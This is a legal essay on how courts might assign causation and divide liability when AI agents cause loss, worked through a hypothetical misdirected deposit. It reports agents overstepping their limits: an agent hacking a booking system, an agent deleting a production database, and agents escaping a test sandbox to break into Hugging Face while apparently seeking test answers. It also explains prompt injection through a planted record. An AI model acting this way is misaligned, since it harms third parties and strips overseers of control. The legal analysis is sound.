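All these problems could arise in the deposit case. Jurors might dismiss one outdated entry as minor compared with a disabled safeguard, even though the loss required both. They might also blame the agent builder for poor security unrelated to the payment. In the two-tool variant, the phrase allows the sensible answer that both records companies were causes, but it doesn't explain why.

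The old exception was also too narrow. In Wright's example, a chain should hold 200 pounds, but Bob carelessly lets a link rust, so it can hold only 150. Carol carelessly hangs 220 pounds on the chain, and it breaks at the rusty link. Carol's load would have broken even a sound chain, and the rusty chain would have broken under a permitted load of 200 pounds, so neither person's carelessness was a but-for cause. The exception does not apply, because a rusty link is a passive condition, not an active force. This matters for agents because stale records, excessive permissions and missing checks are often passive conditions too.

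Justice Lowy of the Massachusetts court, joined by one colleague, agreed with the result in *Doull* but opposed abandoning the phrase, saying that the majority was curing "confusion that does not exist". He thought the old test already required conduct to make a real difference, and that dropping it would hurt people with good claims. The majority kept the test for cases involving asbestos and other toxic substances, where it may be impossible to prove which exposures were necessary. For cases like *Anderson*, it told judges to explain the two fires to the jury and then state the exception directly.

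### Material contribution and the UK taskforce

English law relaxes the but-for test through a doctrine called material contribution to damage. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries and British territories, traced the doctrine to *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956) in a summary of *Williams v The Bermuda Hospitals Board* (2016). In *Bonnington*, a worker developed a lung disease from breathing dust from two sources, and the employer was at fault for only one of them. Nobody could attribute the disease to either source alone, because all the dust together had caused it. The worker could succeed by showing that the dust from the source the employer was at fault for had made a material contribution, meaning one that was more than trivial.

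Lawyers disagree about whether this principle is an exception to the but-for test. Turton (2015), in *Using NESS to overcome the confusion*, argues that this is the wrong question because the but-for test was never an adequate account of causation, and that the NESS test identifies the causal issues more clearly.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement on how English law applies to harms that people cause unintentionally by using AI. The taskforce is led by industry and supported by the Ministry of Justice, and its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026; Whittaker, *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*). The statement does not bind any court, but Whittaker, a member of the expert group that the drafters consulted, says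 that courts have widely cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

The taskforce concluded that the but-for test is generally flexible enough for AI. It recognized that an AI system's workings may be too opaque for anyone to tell what would have happened otherwise, but it did not think this problem was unique to AI (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) says experts could investigate by changing the prompts and seeing how the output changes.

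After a public consultation, the taskforce added a discussion of material contribution. *AI and liability* (2026), by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says this principle applies when several parties breach their duties and contribute to one harm, but no single contribution was necessary or sufficient for it. The taskforce saw "no reason in principle" why courts could not use it for AI harms. It noted that the Supreme Court had recently endorsed the principle beyond its usual setting of industrial disease and medical negligence.

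In the taskforce's example, one waste plant is staffed only by humans and another is controlled by an AI system. Both carelessly discharge equal amounts of waste into a river, and together they push the pollution past a threshold (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, *What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability*, 2026). The example shows that an AI system's involvement does not change the causal question. It is less clear that material contribution is needed to establish causation here.

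Suppose the threshold is 100 units. If each plant discharges 60, both are necessary to reach it, so both are ordinary but-for causes. If each discharges 120, either is sufficient alone, as in the two-fires case. When two equal discharges together reach the threshold, each must be either necessary or sufficient. But if three plants discharge 60 units each, no single plant is necessary, because the other two cross the threshold without it, and none is sufficient alone. Material contribution would then cover a case that the other tests miss, as it could for the fifty agents that crash the ticket website.

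The original deposit case doesn't need the principle, because each company's carelessness was a but-for cause. It is unclear whether the principle covers the two-tool variant. Mishcon de Reya's description excludes the variant, since each tool's error was sufficient alone. Mills & Reeve's broader description includes the variant, since it covers harm that would have happened without any one wrongdoer's contribution. The variant also differs from the dust cases, where more dust means more exposure, because a second copy of a wrong account number doesn't add to the first. An English court could reasonably hold both records companies responsible, but it would have to extend the principle or recognize a separate rule for duplicate causes.

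The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, whose members represent injured people, doubted that the law's flexibility would be enough. Responding to the draft of *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), it warned that a claimant with little evidence might not find a law firm willing to take the case, because nobody could predict how a court would treat causation. The addition of material contribution partly addresses this criticism by giving claimants another argument when several known parties contributed to the harm. Claimants must still show that each party's conduct contributed something.

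### When nobody knows which party did it

In the cases so far, courts know the facts and the problem is how to describe them. They use different rules when they know that someone's carelessness caused the harm but cannot tell whose.

The best-known American example is *Summers v. Tice*, a 1948 California Supreme Court case. Two hunters carelessly fired toward a companion, and a pellet hit him in the eye. Nobody could tell which gun it came from. Under the ordinary rule, the injured man would have lost against both hunters, since neither was more likely than not to have fired that pellet. The court instead made each hunter liable unless he could prove that the pellet was not his. Kohn notes that courts reserve this rule for cases in which only one of the parties can be the cause, so it does not suit the two-tool variant, in which both tools were causes.

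Market-share liability extends the idea to many companies that sold the same product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court considered claims by women whose mothers had taken the drug DES during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and decades later the women could not tell whose pills their mothers had taken. The court allowed them to recover from each manufacturer in proportion to its share of the market, unless the manufacturer could show that it had not made those pills. The method works best when the products carry roughly the same risk, because otherwise a company's share of sales does not approximate its share of the harm.

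In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer. Scientists could not identify which exposure had caused it. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a worker only had to show that an employer's breach of duty had materially increased the risk. This is a weaker requirement than material contribution to damage, which requires the defendant to have contributed to the harm itself. According to Mills & Reeve, the UK taskforce thought that courts could use either approach for AI harms if the but-for test proved unworkable.

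English courts have limited the *Fairchild* approach. Deka Chambers describes *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority*, in which a premature baby developed an eye condition after receiving too much oxygen. The claimant argued that the oxygen had materially increased the risk. But the condition had several other possible causes, the claimant could not show that the oxygen had caused or contributed to it, and the claim failed. Many agent failures look more like *Wilsher* than *Fairchild*. A bad payment might result from a stale record, an ambiguous instruction or a model's mistake, which are different kinds of risk, unlike repeated exposure to the same asbestos dust.

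These rules fit the deposit case poorly if the agent's steps were logged. The log would show which tool the agent called, which number it returned and which number went into the payment. A court would have no reason to treat the records companies like the hunters in *Summers*, because the log would show where the wrong number came from.

The rules are more useful when there is no log. Suppose the firm's agent picks one of two records tools at random and keeps no record of its choice. The companies that own the tools both carelessly failed to update the client's account number, but the agent called only one tool. The client is in the same position as the man in *Summers*, and a court could require each company to prove that the agent did not call its tool. If Tool A handled 70% of the firm's lookups and Tool B 30%, a court that borrowed the market-share approach could instead order Tool A's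 owner to pay $63,000 and Tool B's owner to pay $27,000. That would considerably extend a rule that courts developed for drugs.

The reason for the missing log also matters. In *Summers* and *Fairchild*, the injured people could not have obtained better evidence. Companies can usually record which tools their agents call, and a company that chose not to should not benefit from the resulting uncertainty. Enyo Law's *Liability in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore advises lawyers to consider early whether audit logs and testing documents exist and how to preserve them.

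Even a complete log can't show what would have happened under different conditions. It can show that Tool A supplied the wrong number, but not whether a better model would have questioned it or an employee would have noticed the error. *Summers* and market-share liability don't address this uncertainty, because they help a court choose between possible culprits when it already knows what kind of carelessness caused the harm.

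## Does the agent's own choice end the responsibility of the people behind it?

Carelessness creates liability only if it in fact caused the harm and was closely enough connected to it. Lawyers call the second requirement proximate cause. When an AI agent does something nobody requested or expected, the companies behind it may argue that this connection is missing because the agent's action was a superseding cause, a later event that ends an earlier party's responsibility.

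### Foreseeability and the scope of the risk

Factual causation alone would make people liable for almost anything that followed from a mistake. Suppose the client in the deposit case misses a flight because she is on the phone to her bank about the lost money, takes the next flight, and is injured when it crashes. The wrong record is a but-for cause of her injuries, but no court would make the records company pay for them.

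Many courts limit liability to harms that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Section 29 of the third Restatement instead limits it to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct careless. In an example from the commentary, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks a toe. Handing over the gun was careless because the child might have shot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it. The two approaches usually agree, because the risks that make conduct careless are those a reasonable person would foresee.

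The Restatement applies the same rule when someone else's act comes between the carelessness and the harm. In *Derdiarian v. Felix Contracting* (1980), a contractor had not put a proper barrier around a hole in a New York street. A driver who had skipped his epilepsy medicine had a seizure and crashed into the site, and boiling enamel from a kettle burned a worker. The contractor blamed the driver, but New York's highest court held that a jury could still find the contractor liable, because a car entering the site was the danger that a barrier guards against. The contractor did not have to foresee that a driver would have a seizure or that enamel would burn the worker.

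### Does an unexpected step break the chain?

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian user who asked an agent to get them into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped another person from the class. If a human assistant had done this, the user could say that the assistant had freely chosen to break the law. Courts have traditionally been more willing to end an earlier party's responsibility when a later person acted deliberately. The companies behind the agent could similarly argue that the agent chose the method, that nobody had told it to hack anything, and that even its developer could not have predicted its steps.

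The usual reply is that a defendant only has to foresee the kind of error, not the particular one. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce takes this view and thinks a developer or deployer is highly likely to be liable for an AI system's autonomous acts "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It adds that much depends on the system's capabilities, its autonomy and how closely people supervised it or should have. On this view, giving an agent more freedom makes its developer more likely to be liable, because a company that lets software choose its own methods should expect some bad choices.

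A weakness of this reply is that foreseeability depends on how one describes the kind of error. If the kind is "the software did something harmful", every failure is foreseeable, and foreseeability no longer limits responsibility. If it is "the agent found this flaw in this booking system", almost no failure is foreseeable. The Restatement's approach helps because it ties the description to a precaution. A court can ask what the defendant should have done differently, and which accidents that precaution would normally prevent.

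The answer can also differ between parties. A developer that tests its models may know that they sometimes pursue a goal by forbidden means, while someone using an agent to book a fitness class probably doesn't know this. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, Herbosch (2025) argues that users' accountability should grow with their ability to understand the risks. A doctor who knows a tool's error rate has less excuse than a passenger in a self-driving car.

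In the deposit case, the argument that the agent broke the chain of causation is weak. Switching off the confirmation step was careless because a wrong payment might go through, and one did. Keeping outdated records was careless because customers act on them, as the agent did. Neither company had to foresee which client would lose money or why the model would fail to check the number.

A different ending would help both companies. Suppose the bank rejects the payment because the old account has closed. To find the client's new account, the agent posts her personal details on a public forum, and a thief uses them to take out a loan in her name. The outdated number is still a but-for cause, since the right number would have worked. But identity theft is not the risk that makes an outdated account number dangerous, and a payment check does not protect privacy. The client would have a better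 claim against the firm for letting an agent with access to private data post in public. The agent's unexpected step therefore puts the loss outside the scope of responsibility for some careless acts but not others.

An error can be rare and still foreseeable. Herbosch cites the Learned Hand test, under which failing to take a precaution is careless only if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm. If one in 5,000 deposit returns of $90,000 went to the wrong account, the expected loss would be $18 per payment. A check that cost $5 in employee time and caught these errors would be worthwhile, even though 99.98% of payments would be fine without it.

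The PocketOS deletion is a harder case because the agent did depart from its task. But Railway already let website users undo a deletion within two days, so it knew that customers sometimes delete volumes by mistake, and a mistaken deletion through the API is the same kind of event. PocketOS had also left a production key in a file that the agent could read. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, points out that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded the access it had. A deployer can foresee much of what an agent might do from its access, even if its instructions forbid most of it.

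### When someone plants false information

Suppose a fraudster breaks into the records tool before the agent looks up the client's account, and replaces the old number with the fraudster's own. The agent reads the planted number and sends the $90,000 there. The fraudster's act is a stronger candidate for a superseding cause than the agent's own step, because a human deliberately committed a crime.

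A crime does not automatically end the responsibility of people who were careless earlier. In *Home Office v Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers in charge of young offenders on an island went to bed and left them unsupervised. Several tried to escape by boat and damaged a yacht. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to the yacht's owner, because such an escape was the obvious danger of leaving the offenders alone. American courts generally reach the same result when the risk of a crime is part of what made the earlier conduct careless.

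Payment fraud is a common reason for a confirmation step, so the fraudster's crime would probably not excuse the property firm if the step could have stopped the fraud. An employee who phoned the client would have discovered the false number, but one who only compared the payment with the altered record would have approved it.

The records company's failure to update the client's number no longer matters, because the agent never saw the old number. The relevant question is now whether the company's security was careless. If its system was poorly protected, that was careless because it risked a break-in. If its security was reasonable, no carelessness by the company contributed to the loss, so the crime has no earlier responsibility to supersede.

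The fraudster might instead hide an instruction in the client's record for the agent to use a new account. This is a form of prompt injection, an attack that redirects an agent through the text it reads. An agent builder that knew of such attacks and still let text from a record override the firm's payment rules would struggle to argue that the result was unforeseeable.

The developer of a general-purpose model has a better defence. The UK taskforce, as Pinsent Masons quotes it, considers developers and deployers unlikely to be liable when a bad actor misuses their AI, unless the AI was obviously dangerous or the company could and should have prevented the misuse. The more general the AI's purpose, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for them to be liable. The exception for preventable misuse fits the property firm much more easily than the developer, because the firm switched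 off a working check.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

In California, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in their defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added this rule to the California Civil Code as section 1714.46. Defendants may still raise any other defence, including with evidence about causation or foreseeability, and may present evidence of the comparative fault of "any other person or entity".

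When Assemblymember Maggy Krell introduced the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) that January, it contained only the ban, and covered only defendants who had developed or used AI. Senators added those exceptions in September to clarify which defences and evidence would remain, according to the Legislature's analysis. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), Krell justified the law with cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

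The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". The ban does not create a new kind of liability, so a plaintiff must still prove everything the claim normally requires. The table applies the ban to arguments the companies in the deposit case might make.

| Argument | Effect of section 1714.46 |
|---|---|
| The firm: the agent made the payment by itself, so the firm is not responsible | Barred |
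| The firm: the records company supplied the wrong number | Allowed, as evidence of another company's fault |
| The agent builder: no reasonable company could have foreseen an error of this kind | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The model developer: a more carefully trained model would have made the same payment | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| The records company: the agent caused the loss by itself | Possibly outside the section, if the company only runs a database and does not use AI |

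Courts may find it hard to separate the first and third arguments. A company could use the same logs to argue that the agent acted independently, which is barred, and that nobody could have expected what it did, which is allowed. The most natural reading is that evidence about what the company knew and could have prevented is admissible, but the agent's independence is not in itself an excuse.

The words "person or entity" also matter because, if software is neither, a company can't ask a jury to assign part of the fault to the agent. If it could, that part of the loss might fall on a defendant with no money.

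### Why an agent cannot take the blame

A legal person can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Companies have this status, but AI agents do not. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit expects US courts to keep it that way, noting that agents cannot pay damages or appear in court. Making an agent a legal person would not help the client recover her deposit unless the law also required someone to provide the agent with assets or insurance. Herbosch thinks personhood is unnecessary for now, since today's agents resemble ordinary products, whose makers are usually in the best position to prevent harm.

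An early attempt to blame the software failed in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Air Canada's chatbot told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim a bereavement discount afterwards. The airline refused to pay because its policy did not allow this, and it denied responsibility for the chatbot's statement. The tribunal said this denial amounted to treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". It rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. As Frankfurt Kurnit explains, the tribunal held that a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot.

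The decision does not bind other courts. It involved only one company, so the tribunal did not have to choose among the airline, the chatbot's builder and the developer of its model. But a German court took a similar approach in June 2026, when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the answers.

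Schneier thinks the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, a company that would be liable for an employee's mistake could escape liability by replacing the employee with software that makes the same mistake. This is a good argument for holding the deployer liable, but it doesn't show that the deployer alone should pay, since the software's builder may have caused the failure.

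### Is an AI agent like an employee?

In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and under the principal's control. Frankfurt Kurnit notes that the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* requires both to agree to the relationship. Software can't agree, and the Restatement's commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Agency law therefore doesn't apply directly to AI, though US courts can borrow its rules.

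Some of these rules decide when an agent's promises bind the principal. Actual authority can come from the principal's instructions, settings or habit of letting the agent do certain tasks. Apparent authority arises when the principal's own words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. A principal may also ratify an unauthorised deal by knowingly accepting its benefits. In the Davos case, Sebastian Heyneman had not approved a sponsorship, so the businessman would have needed to show that something Heyneman did made the agent's offer look authorised, not just that the agent sounded confident.

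Under the rules for injuries, an employer is vicariously liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their employment, even if the employer was careful. An employee who carelessly sends a deposit to the wrong account is still acting within that scope. Employers are usually not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors, who control how they do their work. The property firm might compare its agent to a contractor, because another company built it. The client could reply that the firm set the agent's permissions and could stop it at any time, which looks more like employment.

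The comparison with an employee may not help the client much. An employer is normally vicariously liable only if the employee did something wrong, and a human employee who trusted the account number in the records might not have been careless. The client has a simpler claim against the firm for its own decision to switch off the check.

Agency law can also apply to the companies that supply AI. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California allowed discrimination claims to proceed on the theory that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, had acted as an agent of the employers using its software. Workday is a company, so the court did not need to treat the software as a person.

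English law reaches a similar position on different grounds. In the UK taskforce's view, a firm is not vicariously liable for an AI tool, because the tool is not a person and cannot commit a legal wrong. The firm can still be vicariously liable for an employee who uses the tool carelessly. It also cannot use the tool to escape a non-delegable duty, which is a duty to ensure that care is taken, whoever does the work. In *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), the UK Supreme Court held that a school owed such a duty to a pupil who nearly drowned in a swimming lesson, even though an independent contractor ran the lesson.

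Courts recognise these duties mainly when someone vulnerable depends on the defendant's care, as patients and schoolchildren do. A hospital that let an AI system monitor its patients would have trouble avoiding liability by blaming the system. The property firm's client is less likely to be owed such a duty, so she would probably base her claim on her contract or the firm's own carelessness.

### The FTC chairman on "rogue" agents

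US officials have begun to challenge companies that say their agents went rogue. The most direct remarks came from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency. Brinsa reports that Ferguson promised at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026 to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, quotes him as saying that if a tool does what someone tells it to do, nobody asks what to do about the tool. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) similarly reports that businesses cannot abdicate responsibility when their agents go wrong.

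Ferguson also said that when companies claimed to have lost control of an AI system, its audit trail later showed it following instructions. That would defeat the superseding cause argument, since an action someone ordered is hardly independent. But PocketOS's agent deleted a database that nobody had told it to delete, so a case against the companies involved would have to rest on the agent's access and the safeguards around it.

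Brinsa cautions that Ferguson's remarks are not law. They also do not make every developer responsible for every use of its product. As a commissioner in 2024, Ferguson dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. Ferguson thought Rytr would have been responsible only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use the tool illegally.

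Treating an agent as a tool makes it hard to apply laws that require intent. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, testified that the main US hacking statute applies to a person who "intentionally" gains access to a computer. If an agent is only a tool, its own aims do not count, and the company behind it may not have intended any break-in. Negligence claims avoid this problem because they require carelessness, not intent. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that experts doubt more broadly that existing US law covers rogue agents, even though the White House wants lawsuits to keep AI safe.

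### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's experimental models escaped an isolated testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents appeared to be looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test and had accessed five customer datasets.

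California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta dismisses talk of "rogue" AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state alleges that OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and behaved unpredictably, but removed safeguards during testing and used a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI itself had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

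The most important allegation is Bonta's claim that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. If this is true, OpenAI had evidence of the same kind of event, as well as general warnings about AI. Its position would resemble that of the officers in *Dorset Yacht*, except that some of the escapes had already happened.

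Bonta also says in the complaint that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The gap supports the claim that OpenAI misled the public. But only incidents before the July attack can show that OpenAI should have foreseen it.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards since the incident. The comparison with other laboratories might help OpenAI argue that its precautions were normal for the industry. But it does little to show that the attack was unforeseeable, because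 OpenAI could have expected a problem that every major laboratory had identified.

AB 316 may also limit OpenAI's defence. It bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy when the system allegedly harmed "the plaintiff". The plaintiff here is the people of California, and OpenAI could dispute whether harm to the public counts as harm to "the plaintiff". Even if AB 316 applies, OpenAI can still argue that the harm was not foreseeable.

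The case may not produce a general ruling on proximate cause in negligence. Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and is not seeking compensation for Hugging Face's losses. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged violations, repayment of improperly obtained money, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

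*Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a proposal by three Harvard researchers to classify AI systems as medieval English law classified animals. In this scheme, owners are responsible for their dogs, even dangerous ones, but wolves are dangerous and have no owner to hold responsible. Farrar presents the Hugging Face attack as a version of the wolf problem. But OpenAI created the agents, ran the test and controlled the environment they escaped from, so OpenAI looks more like the owner of a dangerous dog that got loose.

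Bonta repeated the accusations in a newsletter on 22 November, according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The suit was then less than a week old and still at the complaint stage, so no court had tested the state's allegations.

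## How is the loss divided once several parties are liable?

When a court holds several companies liable for the same harm, it has to decide how much the injured person may collect from each. The companies may then have claims against one another. The rules vary by country and by American state, and they matter most when one company can't pay.

Suppose a court in the deposit case finds three companies careless. It assigns 40% of the fault to the records company, 35% to the agent builder and 25% to the property firm, and none to the model developer or the client. The companies' shares of the $90,000 are then $36,000, $31,500 and $22,500.

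### Who pays if one company is insolvent?

Under joint and several liability, the client can collect the whole $90,000 from any one of the three companies. She can't collect more than that in total, but she can choose the company that has the most money or is easiest to sue. If she chooses the firm, it initially pays four times its own share. Under several-only liability, each company owes her only its own share, so she has to pursue all three.

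If the records company is insolvent, several-only liability leaves the client $36,000 short. Under joint and several liability, she gets her full $90,000, and the builder and the firm must cover the records company's share. Where the law reallocates that share in proportion to fault, the builder bears 35/60 of the loss, or $52,500, and the firm bears 25/60, or $37,500.

As of June 2026, seven American states, including Massachusetts and Virginia, used pure joint and several liability, according to *Joint and Several Liability and Contribution Laws in All 50 States* (2018), a chart that the law firm Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer keeps up to date. Fourteen, including Florida and Tennessee, used several-only liability, and the other 29 used hybrids.

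In many hybrids, a company is liable for the whole loss only if its own fault reaches a threshold. The law firm White and Williams explains that the threshold in Iowa is 50%, and that a company that reaches it is jointly liable only for economic losses. The American Tort Reform Association's *Joint and Several Liability* describes a threshold of about half in Texas. No company in the deposit case comes close to 50%, so in either state the client would bear the insolvent company's share, as she would under several-only liability.

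California's hybrid rule depends on the type of loss. Careless parties there are jointly liable for economic losses, whatever their percentages of fault, but each owes only its own share of losses such as pain and suffering. The client lost money, so if her negligence claims succeeded, she could collect the full amount from one company.

| Situation | Records company bears | Agent builder bears | Firm bears | Client bears |
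|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies can pay | $36,000 | $31,500 | $22,500 | $0 |
| Records company insolvent, joint and several liability with reallocation | $0 | $52,500 | $37,500 | $0 |
| Records company insolvent, several-only liability or a 50% threshold | $0 | $31,500 | $22,500 | $36,000 |

Thresholds work poorly in agent cases. The more companies contribute to an agent, the smaller each one's percentage tends to be, and the less likely any of them is to reach 50%. An injured person could therefore lose the protection of joint liability because the agent had many suppliers. A lower threshold, such as the 15% Texas used in toxic substance cases until 2003, would reduce this problem. All three companies in the deposit case would exceed 15%.

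Courts have disagreed about which rule is fairer. In *Summers v. Tice*, the case of the two hunters, the California Supreme Court held that an innocent victim should not go uncompensated just because nobody can apportion the harm. In the opinion, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Allocation of Liability*, the court left any division to the wrongdoers. The Tennessee Supreme Court later rejected joint and several liability because it could impose liability "out of all proportion to fault", according to testimony submitted to the Pennsylvania General Assembly. Tennessee had just dropped its rule that anyone partly to blame for their own injury got no compensation. The court thought it inconsistent to link liability to fault for injured people but not for defendants.

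Tennessee's argument is stronger when the injured person was careless too. If the client is blameless, several-only liability also divides the loss out of proportion to fault, because she bears 40% of it though she did nothing wrong. The firm would pay more than its share under the other rule, but it was careless and chose to do business with the records company, while the client probably didn't know the company existed.

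### Recovering money from the other companies

A company that pays more than its share can usually claim contribution from the others. If the firm pays the client the full $90,000, it can seek $36,000 from the records company and $31,500 from the builder.

If the records company is insolvent, the firm may recover only the builder's $31,500 and bear the remaining $58,500. Had the client collected from the builder instead, the builder could have recovered $22,500 from the firm and would have borne $67,500. Without reallocation, the client's choice of whom to sue determines which company bears the records company's share.

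A few states restrict contribution much more severely. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer report that wrongdoers in Alabama generally have no right to contribution from one another unless they have a valid indemnity agreement. The firm could pay the entire loss there and recover nothing from the other two parties, even though it was the least at fault.

In most states, a company that settles can't seek contribution from another unless the settlement also ends the other company's liability to the injured person. If the firm paid the client $90,000 and obtained a release only for itself, it might lose its claims against the records company and the builder. The time limit for a contribution claim usually runs from the date of payment, so the firm might still be able to sue them after the client's deadline for suing them had passed.

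In England and Wales, the *Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978* governs these claims. Anyone liable for damage can seek contribution from anyone else liable for the same damage, even if one is liable for breach of contract and the other for negligence. This helps in the deposit case, where the firm has a contract with the client but the records company doesn't. A company that settles in good faith can also claim contribution without proving that it was liable, as long as the facts alleged against it would, if true, have made it liable.

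The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects deployers to seek contributions from developers. In its example, which Bishop and Richards-Gaskin describe, an NHS trust that is liable to a patient for harm from a defective diagnostic tool could seek a contribution from the tool's developer.

Unlike contribution, indemnity moves the whole loss from one party to another. For example, a shop that innocently sells a defective product can often make the manufacturer reimburse everything the shop had to pay. Under the 1978 Act, a court can order a contribution that amounts to a complete indemnity, or exempt a party from contributing.

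### How do courts choose the percentages?

Section 8 of the apportionment volume of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* lists two main factors for dividing responsibility among several parties with different degrees of blame. One is the nature of the conduct that created the risk, including whether the person knew about the risk, was indifferent to it or intended the harm. The other is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm.

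How these factors apply to the deposit case is open to argument. The firm deliberately switched off a working check, whereas the records company may only have missed an update, so a jury could find the firm more blameworthy. The firm could reply that the wrong number came from the records company, whose job was to keep such numbers correct. The but-for test can't settle which of them is more to blame, because the loss wouldn't have happened if either had been careful.

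Another jury might reasonably assign 50% to the firm, 30% to the records company and 20% to the builder. The firm's share would double from $22,500 to $45,000. In Iowa, that share would also reach the threshold for joint liability, so the client could collect the full $90,000 from the firm. A disagreement over percentages can therefore change who bears the risk that one of the parties is insolvent.

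English law is at least as open-ended. The amount of a contribution under the 1978 Act must be "just and equitable", given the extent of the party's responsibility for the damage. The Court of Appeal called this a "semi-structured discretion" in *Brian Warwicker Partnership v HOK International*, according to the Litigation Letter's *Assessing contribution*. The court held that judges may consider matters that didn't cause the damage, but should give most weight to responsibility for the damage itself. If the records company destroyed its logs after the payment, for example, a judge might consider that, but should give more weight to the failure to update the account number.

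The UK Supreme Court's *Jackson v Murray and another* (2015) shows how far experienced judges can differ in dividing blame. A 13-year-old girl stepped out from behind a school bus at dusk, and a driver doing about 50 miles an hour hit her. The trial judge put her share of responsibility at 90%, and an appeal court reduced it to 70%. The Supreme Court reduced it to 50%, by three votes to two. On a $90,000 loss, an injured person would receive $9,000, $27,000 and $45,000 under the three decisions.

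The judges all considered the same accident, looking at how much each person's conduct had contributed to the harm, which English lawyers call causative potency, and how blameworthy each person was. Lord Reed, who gave the lead judgment, accepted that there is no demonstrably correct division, so appeal courts should leave a trial judge's figure alone unless it falls outside the range of reasonable disagreement or the judge made an identifiable error. He thought 70% fell outside that range because the driver was at least equally to blame.

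Ordinary people disagree just as widely. In *Dividing Responsibility*, Votruba (2020) asked 210 American adults to read about Rick, who speeds in fog and hits a bus that has run out of gas and is partly blocking the road. They divided responsibility among Rick, the weather, the bus, luck and anything else. Among those who thought Rick was negligent, his average share was 63%, but answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The standard deviation was almost 27 percentage points, or about $24,000 in the deposit case.

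Almost four in five of the participants who considered Rick negligent gave him a multiple of ten, and most of the others chose a multiple of five. People who tend to explain behavior by personality blamed Rick more than people who tend to explain it by circumstances, but these tendencies accounted for only about 6% of the variation in how much people blamed him.

Real jurors discuss a case before agreeing on a figure, which Votruba notes could bring their views closer together. They would also hear much more evidence. But the experiment involved a simple car accident, whereas a jury in an agent case would have to compare a stale database entry with a software design choice. The 40%, 35% and 25% in the deposit case are best understood as one defensible answer, not as measurements. Researchers have proposed formulas for such shares, but courts don't use them.

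### What if the client was careless too?

Suppose the agent had told the client that it would send the money to an account ending in 4417, and she had seen the message but not noticed that those were the last digits of her old account. A court might assign her 10% of the fault and reduce the companies' percentages in proportion, to 36%, 31.5% and 22.5%. She would bear $9,000 of the loss and could claim $81,000: $32,400 from the records company, $28,350 from the builder and $20,250 from the firm.

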